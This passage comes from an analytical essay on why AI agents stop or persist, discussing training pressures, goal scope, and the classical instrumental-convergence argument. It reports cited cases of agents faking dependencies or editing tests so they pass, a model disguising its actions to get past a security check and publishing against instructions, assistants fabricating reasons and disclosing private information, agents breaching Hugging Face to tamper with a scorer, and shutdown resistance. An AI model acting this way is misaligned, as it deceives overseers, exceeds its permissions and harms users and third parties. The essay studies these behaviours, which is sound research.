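This is close to a controlled experiment. The model could use at most 200,000 tokens either way, at the same price per token, so neither the real limit nor the price can explain why it worked longer. The apparent limit did change, which supports the earlier explanation that the model was working to a misjudged deadline. However, Cognition gives no counts, and it was announcing a new version of its own product. The small models with the broken search tool also delayed their answers when researchers gave them more actions, but those researchers had stated the budget openly.

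Cognition suspected that the behavior came from training. The model ran many tool calls in parallel early in a session and became more cautious as it neared the limit, which suggested to Cognition that the model had learned how much text its tool calls would produce. Cognition was guessing from outside Anthropic, but the guess is sensible. If Anthropic gave no reward to training runs that overflowed the context window, wrapping up early would have protected the model's score, and underestimating the remaining space would have been safer than overestimating it.

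Anthropic no longer saw the tendency in Claude Opus 4.5. Its promotional customer story *Working at the frontier* describes Cognition leaving the newer Claude Fable 5 to work overnight.

### How much this explains

Length pressure probably explains more about how soon models stop than about why they stop at all. R1-Zero's reward had no term for length, and its responses grew for thousands of training steps. It still learned to finish and give an answer, since it could earn points only by doing so before the cut-off. The s1 model learned to end its reasoning by copying 1,000 examples of reasoning that ended, without any length penalty in that training.

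The size of the effect in commercial agents is unknown. *DAPO* states that the public reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 conceal key training details, and outsiders know even less about the reward formulas behind GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku. Most published experiments also involve mathematics, where a model writes one long answer. The results may not apply to coding agents, which work in many short turns and get new evidence from their tests.

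A length penalty may also teach a model only a habit of brevity and no concern for time, since the penalty no longer applies once the model is in use. The difference would matter on an unusual job, such as one where a test fails at random one time in five. An agent that valued both time and success would run that test more times than usual, while an agent with only the habit would stop after its usual two runs.

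L1 falls between these cases. It adjusts the length of its reasoning to a number in the instructions, so it has more than a fixed habit of being brief. But training taught it to hit that number. When the instructions ask for 4,000 tokens on an easy problem, the exact version tries to write 4,000, whether or not the extra tokens are useful.

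## Do pass-or-fail rewards and short training episodes keep a model's goals small?

Length penalties affect how long a model works, and two other features of training may affect what it works toward. A coding task is usually scored only as pass or fail, and the score comes at the end of an episode, which is one attempt at the task. If a model's goals reflect what earned it good scores, they might be just as limited, such as getting this test to pass by the end of this run. An agent with that goal would gain very little from checking its work a hundredth time and nothing from guarding the file after the run ends.

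### When every attempt passes

*What Broke & Why* describes a typical arrangement, in which developers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software projects. At the end of each episode, a program ran the project's tests and rewarded the model if they passed. A passing repair earned the same reward whether the model had checked it once or twenty times.

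Many developers use GRPO, in which an attempt's advantage depends on how its score compares with its group's average. *FC-SWE* (2026), which trains coding agents to recover from failed repairs, describes GRPO as "critic-free", meaning that no second network estimates the expected score. If all eight attempts in a group pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

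If each attempt passes independently with probability *p*, all eight pass with probability *p*^8. The last column of the table is the sum of the advantages of the passing attempts in each group, averaged over all groups. It roughly measures how much a group can change the model.

| Success rate | Groups in which all eight pass | Average total advantage of passing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 3.7 |
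| 90% | 43% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.21 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.021 |

The pressure on the model to improve shrinks as it approaches certainty, although a rare failure still weighs heavily in its own group. When one attempt in eight fails, its advantage is −2.65, while each of the seven successes gets +0.38. If only the failed attempt skipped a check, training clearly teaches the model to run that check. The failure's advantage stays at −2.65 however good the model becomes, but groups with a single failure become about ten times rarer as the success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%. Larger groups help because they are more likely to include a failure. With 64 attempts per group, only 53% of groups would pass completely at a 99% success rate.

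The worked example of the repaired test shows how weak the training signal for an extra check can be. An agent succeeds 98.75% of the time with three checks and 99.375% of the time with four. An experimenter would need about 1,900 attempts at each number of checks to see that difference clearly (a gap of two standard errors). Training can include that many attempts, so a model could learn to run the fourth check. The experimenter would need more than 120,000 attempts each with nine and ten checks to see the benefit of the tenth.

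An unreliable grader makes this harder. Suppose the agent's repairs are correct 99.9% of the time, but the grader wrongly rejects one correct repair in a hundred because a test sometimes times out. In 10,000 attempts, about 10 recorded failures are real and about 100 are the grader's mistakes. Random mistakes don't push the model in any consistent direction, but they make the real failures harder to learn from. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the model may learn it. When the grader passes a faulty repair, further checking can't improve the score, so the model learns nothing from the fault.

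All this applies to tasks the model has nearly mastered. On tasks it fails half the time, a check that catches faults earns a strong reward, and developers have good reason to train on such tasks. *FC-SWE* concentrates on failures. When a program rejects the agent's repair, the training system resets the attempt and lets the agent resume with limited evidence of what went wrong. A model could learn to check thoroughly on hard tasks and keep doing so on easy ones. A group in which every attempt passes wouldn't correct this, because attempts with one check and with twenty both get an advantage of zero. Pass-or-fail training therefore helps explain why the number of checks doesn't keep rising, but something else has to keep it low.

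### Does the model want the reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a model need not end up wanting the reward. When the programmer's agent passes in training, the update strengthens whatever led to the pass, such as reading the error message, opening the right file and running the test. The agent could end up with a set of habits or an aim to produce working code, and in either case it wouldn't have to care about the 1 that the grader recorded.

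If Turner is right, we can't infer a model's goal from its reward, much as Soares expected. A model trained to pass tests won't necessarily become a maximizer, but capping its reward doesn't guarantee that its goal will be capped.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, says it is plausible that training produces models that want to score well. Scoring well is a simple goal that applies to every training task, so training might reinforce it more broadly than any one habit. In the essay's terms, a model is reward-seeking if its goal is "performing well according to the training criteria", even if it doesn't care about the reward number itself. The essay also reports early signs of similar motivations in some current models.

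Such a goal could still be limited. Many training methods restrict how much a single update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher score doesn't reinforce the action further. Redwood Research suggests in an essay that a model trained this way might care about its score only up to a point, but also gives reasons why the same restriction could favor a model that seeks influence instead.

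### Nothing after the score counts

Reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the rewards that follow it. Their discounted sum is called the return:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward at the current step, *r*₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of the episode, and the sum stops there. Suppose the programmer's agent leaves behind a script that protects the repaired file from tomorrow's edits. The script takes effect after the episode ends, so the agent gets the same reward with or without it, unless writing it uses up steps the agent needed. Training therefore doesn't encourage the precaution or reliably remove it.

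This is mainly relevant to the classical prediction that an agent will gather resources and guard its success. Extra checks before scoring can still raise the score, and a short episode limits them only in the way a ten-minute deadline limited Sia.

*Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single conversation. If a model does a task and then receives a separate score for finding mistakes in its own work, the review is a different episode. If a developer gives one score to a week's work by fifty agents, all of that work is one episode, even if each agent ran for only an hour.

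The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "beyond-episode goals" for goals about what happens after a training episode ends. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he describes two ways a model could acquire one even though training doesn't directly favor it. The model might learn a goal that has no time limit. "Keep this test passing" and "have this test pass when the grader looks" require almost the same work until the episode ends, so training can't easily separate them. Alternatively, a model that understands it is in training might have a long-term goal and score well to protect it. Training could then reinforce that goal because it led to good scores.

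### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) analyzes how goals that fit the training could lead to unwanted behavior in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar accept Turner's point that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward, and assume only that it learns some goal. In their model, a goal is a list of rewards, one for each possible state of the agent's world. They call a goal training-compatible if everything the agent did in training was the best choice under that goal.

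Different goals can fit the same training. Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put an agent in a state it never visited in training and let it choose between shutting down and continuing. Shutting down leads to a final state, whose reward the agent collects once. If it continues, it can reach other states and return to some of them repeatedly. None of these states appeared in training, so swapping their rewards leaves the goal compatible with the training.

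For example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent gets a reward of 1 for shutting down, or it can stay in another state forever and get 0.05 per step. With discounting, staying forever is worth ten times the per-step reward, or 0.5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0.05, so the agent stays.

Each goal that favors shutting down has a swap like this for every state the agent can return to often enough. If there are *n* such states, at least *n* compatible goals favor continuing for each one that favors shutting down. The share that favors continuing is therefore at least

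*n*/(*n* + 1)

With nine such states, that is 90%. A state counts only if its discounted visits add up to more than 1. If the agent takes ten steps to reach a state and then stays there, the discounted visits add up to 3.9 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.004 when γ is 0.5. The theorem is therefore much weaker for an agent that gives little weight to the future.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Two that Krakovna and Kramar list are that training picks the agent's goal at random from the compatible ones, and that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. The second doesn't fit an ordinary stop. A coding agent has finished many training episodes by submitting a repair, so the situation is familiar when its test passes. The theorem is more relevant to an unfamiliar choice, such as whether to let its operators replace it halfway through a job.

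### Fitness-seekers and the long term

*Fitness-Seekers* offers an argument against Carlsmith's second route. A model that scores well to serve a long-term goal needs extra reasoning to recognize when a good score no longer serves that goal and stop seeking one. The model never uses that reasoning in training, so it might lose it. It would then be a "fitness-seeker", a model that values scoring well, or being selected for use, as an end in itself.

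Different fitness-seekers would have goals that cover different stretches of time. One might aim for a high reward over the whole episode. Another might aim only for the highest return on its current action. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, these two behave alike in ordinary cases. A third might aim to be the version that the company deploys, even if that means giving up reward now. Its goal extends past the scoring of the episode. It would hide any behavior that could lead developers to withdraw it, which makes it harder to detect.

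Redwood Research doesn't expect short-term goals to last in capable models. A goal such as "maximize current reward" gives a model little reason to pass the goal on to its future self. If the model also has a small long-term goal, that goal may become dominant as the model reflects on its motives, and may spread to other copies of the model through shared notes or memory.

The essay also describes an effect it calls satiation, in which even a slight concern for the long term has little to compete with once a model has nearly everything its short-term goal can give it. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that one goal the AI can't satisfy is enough. Suppose the coding agent mostly wants the test to pass now but also slightly prefers that it still passes next month. The second preference hardly matters while the test is failing, but after the repair it is the only one left to act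 on. The records of coding agents show little sign of this, since the extra steps that Cim and colleagues observed after a successful repair were mostly checks, reading and tidying.

### How long will training episodes be?

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he doesn't expect catastrophic misalignment by default, partly because training episodes are short. Speaking for himself and not the company, he said developers might accidentally train a model to deceive them, but they won't train it on attempts that last a year. He guessed that reinforcement learning might cover "a week or a month at most". It is then natural to expect a model that takes any opportunity to raise its score within that time. A model that takes over the world as a means to its goal would need a much longer-term goal.

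The host, Robert Wiblin, gives a shorter figure in his introduction to the episode, saying that developers are "for now" running reinforcement learning over a week at most. Shah's remark in the transcript was less precise and was about the future. Shah also acknowledged that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, since he knew of no argument that rules it out.

An opposing argument from 2026 is that longer reinforcement learning will make models care more about consequences. Pretraining never rewards a prediction for its effects, because the model is predicting text that already exists and can't change what comes next. Reinforcement learning does reward effects, so a step that achieves nothing by itself, such as gaining access to a server, becomes more likely if it leads to a better score many steps later. The longer the tasks, the more a model gains from planning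 such steps. The effect should also grow as developers devote more of their computing power to reinforcement learning and use tasks that need more general problem-solving.

By the same argument, developers can do a fair amount of reinforcement learning before the model's character changes much, because pretraining has already shaped the model strongly and acting like a decent assistant rarely lowers its score on a mathematics problem. But companies have a commercial reason to go further, because customers will pay for agents that can plan and finish long jobs.

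Both sides can agree that training rewards effects within the episode, but they dispute how far the resulting habits generalize. Caring about consequences doesn't imply caring about them forever, and a model trained on week-long tasks might learn a goal that expires when the week ends. However, a model in use can run for longer than any episode in its training. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its long-running models may act on their own for "hours, days, or even weeks".

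A goal that expires after a week can still be large. According to Redwood Research, the danger from a reward-seeking model depends partly on how much it can do before the reward arrives. A model rewarded after building one training environment has little chance of seizing power first, while one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has a much better chance. Longer episodes also leave more time for ordinary rechecking. An agent that ran one test per minute could run 10,080 in a week.

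### Agents with nothing to do

A model with goals beyond its tasks might pursue them when it had no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. Szeider told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could save notes and send messages to a human operator. Whenever the agent finished a response, the software restarted it with its own last message, for ten cycles.

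The agents spent seven of the 18 runs on projects, four on testing hypotheses about how they themselves worked, and seven on philosophical questions. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects. In one, o3 studied ant colonies, designed an algorithm based on them and wrote a program it had no means of running. In the last cycle, it reasoned through the code, identified four bugs and planned to fix them. In all three of its runs, Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about its own nature.

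No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. In one Opus run, after the operator mentioned being mortal, the model wrote that their exchange might mean more because it would end, and did not try to prolong it.

The agents could have written to the operator to ask for more, and the Claude Sonnet 4 runs sent an average of 8.3 messages each, so their failure to ask is mildly informative. But they couldn't act on the outside world, so they couldn't have gathered resources themselves. The instructions also told them to "proactively choose what to explore", and the software restarted them regardless, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped. Even if the 18 runs were independent, finding no case among them would be consistent with a true rate as high as 15%. And a model with a hidden long-term goal might not reveal it to an operator.

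Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text, and sees the projects of GPT-5 and o3 as a sign that their training favored completing tasks. The results fit that explanation better than they fit a long-term goal that appears only when the agent is free. But the models are from 2025, and ten cycles is a short time.

### Sessions that nobody resets

Most tests of agents start each task from a clean state. Without those resets, an agent could collect tools and information for later tasks, or keep rechecking earlier results.

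*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over long sessions, reports that agents explored and verified less as a session went on and relied more on what they had already built. The average number of steps they took per user request fell by 4.3 from the early to the late part of a session. Some of that is sensible, because an agent that has loaded and cleaned the data doesn't need to do it again. But it also makes early mistakes harder to find. When the researchers reset the environment once partway through, accuracy on the remaining questions improved in sessions that had been going badly and fell in those that had been going well.

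In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), five agents worked through series of research tasks, either keeping their state from one task to the next or starting from scratch. Agents that kept their state generally found useful solutions sooner. Their final results were not consistently better, although Claude Sonnet 4.6's improved a lot. An agent can benefit from earlier work without having planned to, since the files and notes are left over from tasks it had to do anyway.

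Froger and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *No Reset*, a paper under review, by turning two existing sets of agent tasks into long sequences. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, reports that agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as files, messages and earlier mistakes accumulated. The reported problems are drift and compounding errors, which are very different from an agent using a longer session to gather resources and make ever more certain of its results.

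Froger and colleagues' remedy may matter more for the future than their test. They train agents on whole sequences of tasks, so that an agent learns how its earlier actions affect later ones. Voss reports that the improvement carried over to kinds of tasks that weren't in the training. If the scores on later tasks count toward earlier actions, the whole sequence is one episode by Redwood Research's definition. Training would then reward an agent for leaving the code in good order, and perhaps for checking a repair more carefully because later tasks depend on it. Developers have a practical reason to train agents this way, since customers give agents one task after another.

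An experiment could show whether training on sequences of tasks also extends a model's goals. Researchers would give an agent the failing test. In some runs they would tell it that twenty more tasks in the same project will follow, and in others that the user will delete the project that night. Extra preparation in the first case could be good service to the user. In the second case it would be stronger evidence of extended goals, because it couldn't help the user or raise any score. Comparing the same model before and after the training would show whether the longer episodes had caused it.

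## What do models do when the task cannot be finished?

An agent whose test has passed has almost nothing left to gain, whatever its goal. If it stops promptly, we learn little about how hard it would try if it were blocked. A blocked agent can still gain the full value of success, so its behavior tests persistence much more directly.

### Finished and blocked

In the earlier worked example, the agent ran three checks on a finished repair, each with a penalty of 0.01. Now suppose it can't make the test pass because the code needs a package that it can't download. It estimates a 50% chance that a workaround exists and, if one does, a 20% chance that each attempt will find it. Each attempt carries the same 0.01 penalty, and the first has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, ten times as much. Each failure lowers the agent's estimate that a workaround exists, but it makes 14 attempts before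 the expected value of another falls below 0.01.

So an agent that weighs effort against benefit can stop soon after finishing a job but keep trying when it is blocked, even though its goal is the same. An agent with a "good enough" standard would also keep trying, since nothing it has produced meets the standard. An agent that works to a deadline would use all its time, as most agents with the broken search tool did.

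Habit could instead lead a model to stop and ask for what it needs. A programmer who lacks a password usually asks for it, and a model that had learned from such people would do the same. Claude Code sometimes stops for this reason before the work is done, which is often what the user wants.

### Noticing that a task is impossible

An agent may continue with an impossible task because it hasn't noticed the obstacle. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took tasks that agents could complete and removed the tools that every successful run had used. People checked a sample of the altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't.

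GPT-5.5 did best, but it still went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, went ahead with 73.9%, even though it completed more of the original tasks than GPT-5.5 (57.9% compared with 51.1%). Models recognized more of the impossible tasks when they reasoned at length first. Splitting the job between an agent that plans and one that carries out the plan cut the average rate of going ahead from 54.6% to 17.5%.

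The agents with the broken search tool had a different problem. They correctly called the results useless but searched again anyway. A warning that the task is impossible probably wouldn't help them, though it would help Cheng and colleagues' agents.

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven repair jobs, each with a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agents could make the test pass only by editing it, which their instructions forbade. Zhang warned them that the test couldn't be satisfied and gave them up to 50 turns per job.

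None of the models edited the test in the 46 runs where they received no further message. How they ended the run depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Fable reported the problem to a human in all 13 runs where the instructions only marked the test as off limits, but in none of the seven where they told it to stop if it found a flawed test.

When Zhang added a forged message giving permission to edit the test, Sol did so in 2 of 7 runs with a full set of programming tools, and Gemini did so in 1 of 5 runs in another set-up. These samples are tiny, and agents in real use usually have to discover for themselves that a task is impossible. But the results suggest that these models don't break a stated limit merely because they can't finish the task.

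### Faking a finish

Agents did much worse in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026). They were asked to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to get. If the software's tests passed, the agent must have written a fake package or changed the tests.

When no rule banned it, Qwen3.5 Plus faked the package in all 16 runs in an existing harness called SetupX. Matter then added two sentences to the instructions, banning homemade substitutes and telling the agent to report that the setup was impossible. The agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. In a related job where a secret key was missing, the agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test to match.

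Matter also built a simpler harness that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna faked nothing in 16 runs in this harness. The same remedy worked in Repo2Run, another existing harness, only after Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

This is an odd kind of persistence, because the agent has given up on the real package but still produced a passing test, which normally comes just before the end of a run. A fake would be useless to a classical agent that wanted working software, but it would satisfy one that wanted only a passing test, and that agent could then stop. An agent with a strong habit of ending its run after a passing test would stop there too. If the harness offers no recognized way to report failure, the agent can end its run properly only by appearing to succeed.

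### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest report of a change between generations of models. It describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When earlier models met a restriction in their environment, they "would simply stop and return to the user". The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the environment it was supposed to stay in.

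In one case, the model found a significant improvement while working on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post the result only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions said to post it on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions, and published the result. Earlier models gave up on that step. In another case, a security check blocked the model from accessing other systems' private solutions. The model disguised what it was doing to get past the check and told the user so.

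OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on these failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. It then restored limited access. In the several weeks before the July post, it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards.

Longer training episodes could explain the change. An agent that spends an hour on one obstacle runs out of time in a short episode, so training rewards it for moving on or asking, but in a long episode the same hour may lead to success. Greater ability could also explain the change, because an agent that is bad at finding ways around obstacles has little reason to look for them. OpenAI does not separate the two explanations when it says that earlier models "were less persistent and did not manage to find vulnerabilities".

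The missing-package example shows why they are hard to separate. The table keeps the chance that a workaround exists at 50%, and varies how good the agent is at finding it and how much the agent loses with each attempt.

| Chance that one attempt finds an existing way | Attempts before giving up, at a cost of 0.01 | Attempts before giving up, at a cost of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 219 |
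| 1 in 20 | 28 | 76 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 24 |
| 1 in 2 | 6 | 9 |

At a cost of 0.01, the weakest agent gives up at once. It persists if its ability rises to 1 in 20 or if the cost falls to 0.001, which is roughly what a more generous time limit in training might teach it. Someone who saw only that the old model quit and the new one didn't couldn't tell whether ability or cost had changed. Greater ability doesn't always make an agent more persistent. The most able agent in the table gives up after a few failures, because it would probably have found a way by then if there were one.

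Forgetting may also have contributed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them follow instructions for longer. In the newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the model had forgotten it wasn't supposed to leave its environment. He thought its goals were overriding its instructions and described this as an early form of instrumental convergence.

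OpenAI doesn't isolate the cause. It could do so by training two copies of one model, one on short tasks and one on long ones, and giving both the same blocked task with a workaround that either could easily find. If only the copy trained on long tasks used the workaround, ability would be a poor explanation.

Mowshowitz's description fits in one respect, since the model sought access it didn't have to finish its task. But the task wasn't finished then, because the result was still unpublished. OpenAI doesn't report that the model did anything more to secure the result once it was public.

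### An impossible refund

Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) tested six newer models on a more ordinary obstacle. In the scenario, a passenger was owed £350 for a cancelled train but had missed the claim deadline by a week. She told her assistant to get the money by January 4, writing "Try everything possible to get it done, I don't care what it takes", and was then unavailable. The assistants could read the real web, but the harness intercepted all their messages and another model wrote the replies.

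None of the assistants got the refund, though Grok 4.7, from xAI, sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament. Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve simulated weeks. The others fell in between, and persistence led some of them to do things the passenger might not have wanted. Claude Fable 5.1 found a private email about the illness of the passenger's mother, told five organizations about it and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. When the bank asked for identity checks that only the passenger could complete, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses for her.

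The experiment gives only a rough idea of how persistent each model is. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* points out that each model had a single run in a single scenario, and that Gemini identified the scenario as a test partway through. The passenger had also ruled out going back to her, the usual response to an obstacle, so an assistant that reported failure after a day would have disobeyed her.

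The assistants couldn't end their runs, either. A run ended only with a refund or when it reached a limit on time, text or spending, so Grok's messages apparently stopped on day 15 because it had hit a limit, not because it had given up. The harness woke each assistant whenever new mail arrived and otherwise at 9:00 and 17:00 every day, unless the assistant had scheduled an earlier time. To give up, an assistant had to decide again to do nothing each time it was woken, which meant at least 168 times over twelve weeks.

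All six assistants had the same instruction and the same harness, so neither can fully explain why one sent 187 messages and another eight. But the harness could have magnified a small difference. An assistant that writes to more people gets more replies, and each reply wakes it again, giving it another chance to write. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026), the experimenters warned that quick replies from the simulated recipients may have affected the number of messages. With one run per model, we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if the experiment were repeated.

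In much of the traffic, the assistants were also closer to being stuck than to trying everything. The six assistants sent the bank 152 messages, many about identity checks that none of them could pass. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the only assistant to write every week for twelve weeks, and it sent 54 of its 69 messages to the bank.

An assistant that cared only about the refund would have had good reason to keep writing, because it couldn't know that the scenario made a refund impossible, and another email would have taken it almost no effort. But more emails would have taken up the time of the people who had to read them. Opus's eight messages are consistent with three explanations for why it stopped: it took those people into account, it judged further messages useless, or it tends to do less in general.

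### Shutdowns and unfinished tasks

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reported that some models, like Russell's coffee robot, resisted a shutdown that would have left their tasks unfinished. They still had work to do, as the long-running model did, so their resistance doesn't show that they would have tried to protect a finished task.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a case of making sure?

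In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they wanted to know this so they could trick or tamper with the scorer.

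This case is closer to the classical story than other cases of blocked agents are, although many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. Within hours, the agents had worked out answers that would have earned full marks. They kept working instead of submitting them because they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so agents that could already have passed spent days acquiring information and access because of a mistaken belief.

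Outwardly, their behavior resembles that of Bostrom's paperclip maker. But the paperclip maker is almost certain that it has succeeded, while most of these agents expected to fail if they submitted what they had. Their doubt also came from a published paper about the test, whereas the paperclip maker needs no particular reason to doubt. The agents believed they were blocked, and an agent with a "good enough" standard might have done the same.

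The agents would have been making sure in the classical sense only if they had continued after they believed their answers were safe. The investigation can't show whether they would have, because many of them, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them. The investigators also relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and warn that the systems made mistakes.

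The agents took one kind of precaution that classical theory describes. Some set up programs that kept checking whether a file they had prepared was still in place, and asked other agents to do the same in case they crashed. The file was a step toward an unfinished goal, so they were protecting progress rather than a completed task. There seems to be no published case of an agent gathering resources to double-check a task it already believed it had finished.

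One agent in the Hugging Face records came close to facing that choice. Near the end of its run, it was more than 90% confident that its answer was right. It had prepared a further trick that could help if the answer was wrong, but it estimated a less than 5% chance of needing the trick and perhaps a more than 20% chance that the trick would spoil its result. It removed the trick minutes before submitting. A maximizer with those estimates would have done the same, so we can't tell whether the agent would have stopped if the extra step had carried no risk.

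## Does the stopping of today's models count against the classical argument?

Participants in this dispute agree that today's coding agents eventually stop checking their work, but disagree about what this shows. Some hold that the classical argument was only about maximizers and doesn't apply to other kinds of agents. Critics hold that it was meant to predict how capable AI would behave, and that the prediction has so far failed. Others expect the stopping to fade as models become more capable and developers train them to persist.

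### A conditional claim or a forecast?

Read as a conditional, the classical argument is that an agent will keep making sure if it meets all six premises. A coding agent that stops after two test runs evidently fails at least one of them, so it is not a counterexample.

Soares's cauldron argument fits this reading. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the theory. He assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". He also doubts the usual reason for expecting such agents, that optimization would eliminate any system vulnerable to the kind of sure loss Omohundro described.

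On the conditional reading, the argument claims only that its conclusion follows from its premises. That step is arithmetic, so no observation of a real agent could refute it. But we can't use the argument to predict how next year's agents will behave without also forecasting that capable AI systems will come to meet the premises.

The classical authors did apply their argument to AI systems broadly. Omohundro's forecast covered nearly every AI system that became powerful enough, and Bostrom wrote in his definition of instrumental convergence that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same instrumental goals. Later writers applied the idea to trained systems. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes Russell's coffee example to imply that even a policy (a trained system's way of choosing actions) with a goal as simple as fetching coffee would pursue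 survival.

So the critics are right that supporters used the argument to make predictions, but it is much less clear what the argument predicted for the models of 2026. The 2022 paper is about survival, not rechecking, and Bostrom's paperclip counter was a superintelligence.

### Is the theory unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the critics' case most directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote the essay for the AI company Mechanize, whose work their opponents consider dangerous. It criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that present training methods would give a much more powerful AI alien preferences, and that the AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The essay doesn't discuss stopping, but its reasoning applies to it too.

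Barnett and colleagues want predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and don't demand the superintelligence itself as proof. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never appeared in its training data, and they rarely catch it plotting against them. Barnett and colleagues call a theory that makes no testable predictions about such systems "functionally unfalsifiable". To meet the same standard on endless checking, the theory would have to predict how capable an agent must be before its checking starts to grow.

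Yudkowsky and Soares answer that language models are "noisy sources of evidence". Companies trained them to imitate people and seem friendly, so a model's assurance that it is friendly is weak evidence of what goes on inside it. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could doubt a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office in the same way. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but it is unreasonable to believe this without specific evidence.

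Stopping is better evidence than a friendly assurance because it is an action, not a claim the agent makes about itself. But training shapes both the stopping and the assurance. If a model stops because of a length penalty, that shows training can prevent endless checking at today's level of ability. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept this, and doubt only that it would last in a far more capable AI.

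The essay also claims both that the theory predicts nothing testable and that everyday experience with AI counts against it. If the theory predicts nothing about current models, their good behavior can't count against it. The two claims are consistent only if they apply to different versions of the theory, a bold one that predicts trouble now and a cautious one that its supporters fall back on. Barnett and colleagues do accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of something like this, because the two have repeatedly described new evidence as compatible with what they had always said.

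When Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to its insistence on empirical evidence. The objection is fair for the conditional claim, which a proof can establish, but much less convincing for the forecast.

How much the stopping counts against the classical argument depends on how strongly the argument predicted that models wouldn't stop. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance each to the classical forecast and a rival theory that made prompt stopping 95% likely. The table uses Bayes' rule to show how confident that person should still be in the forecast after seeing today's agents stop. The numbers are invented.

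| How likely the forecast made it that today's agents would stop promptly | Belief in the forecast afterward |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% |

The top row applies to readers who think the theory was always about superintelligence, and the bottom row to those who think it covered any agent able to run a test twice. These two groups can agree on every measurement of how many steps agents take after a successful repair and still be 40 points apart, because they disagree about which agents the theory covered.

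### Will the stopping fade?

Tarsney thinks we will choose to build increasingly agentic systems, because systems that carry out complex plans on their own can replace human labor. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies to favor persistent agents. If persistent agents also tend to keep working on tasks they have finished, models trained on longer tasks should take more steps after they succeed.

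The evidence so far mostly suggests that models check less as they become more capable. GPT-6 Luna stopped much sooner after a correct repair than the weaker Laguna-XS.2 did, and the K2 model checked less as its training went on. These were fairly short jobs, though, and nobody has published the same count for a model trained to work for days. OpenAI did report persistence in its long-running model, but on unfinished tasks.

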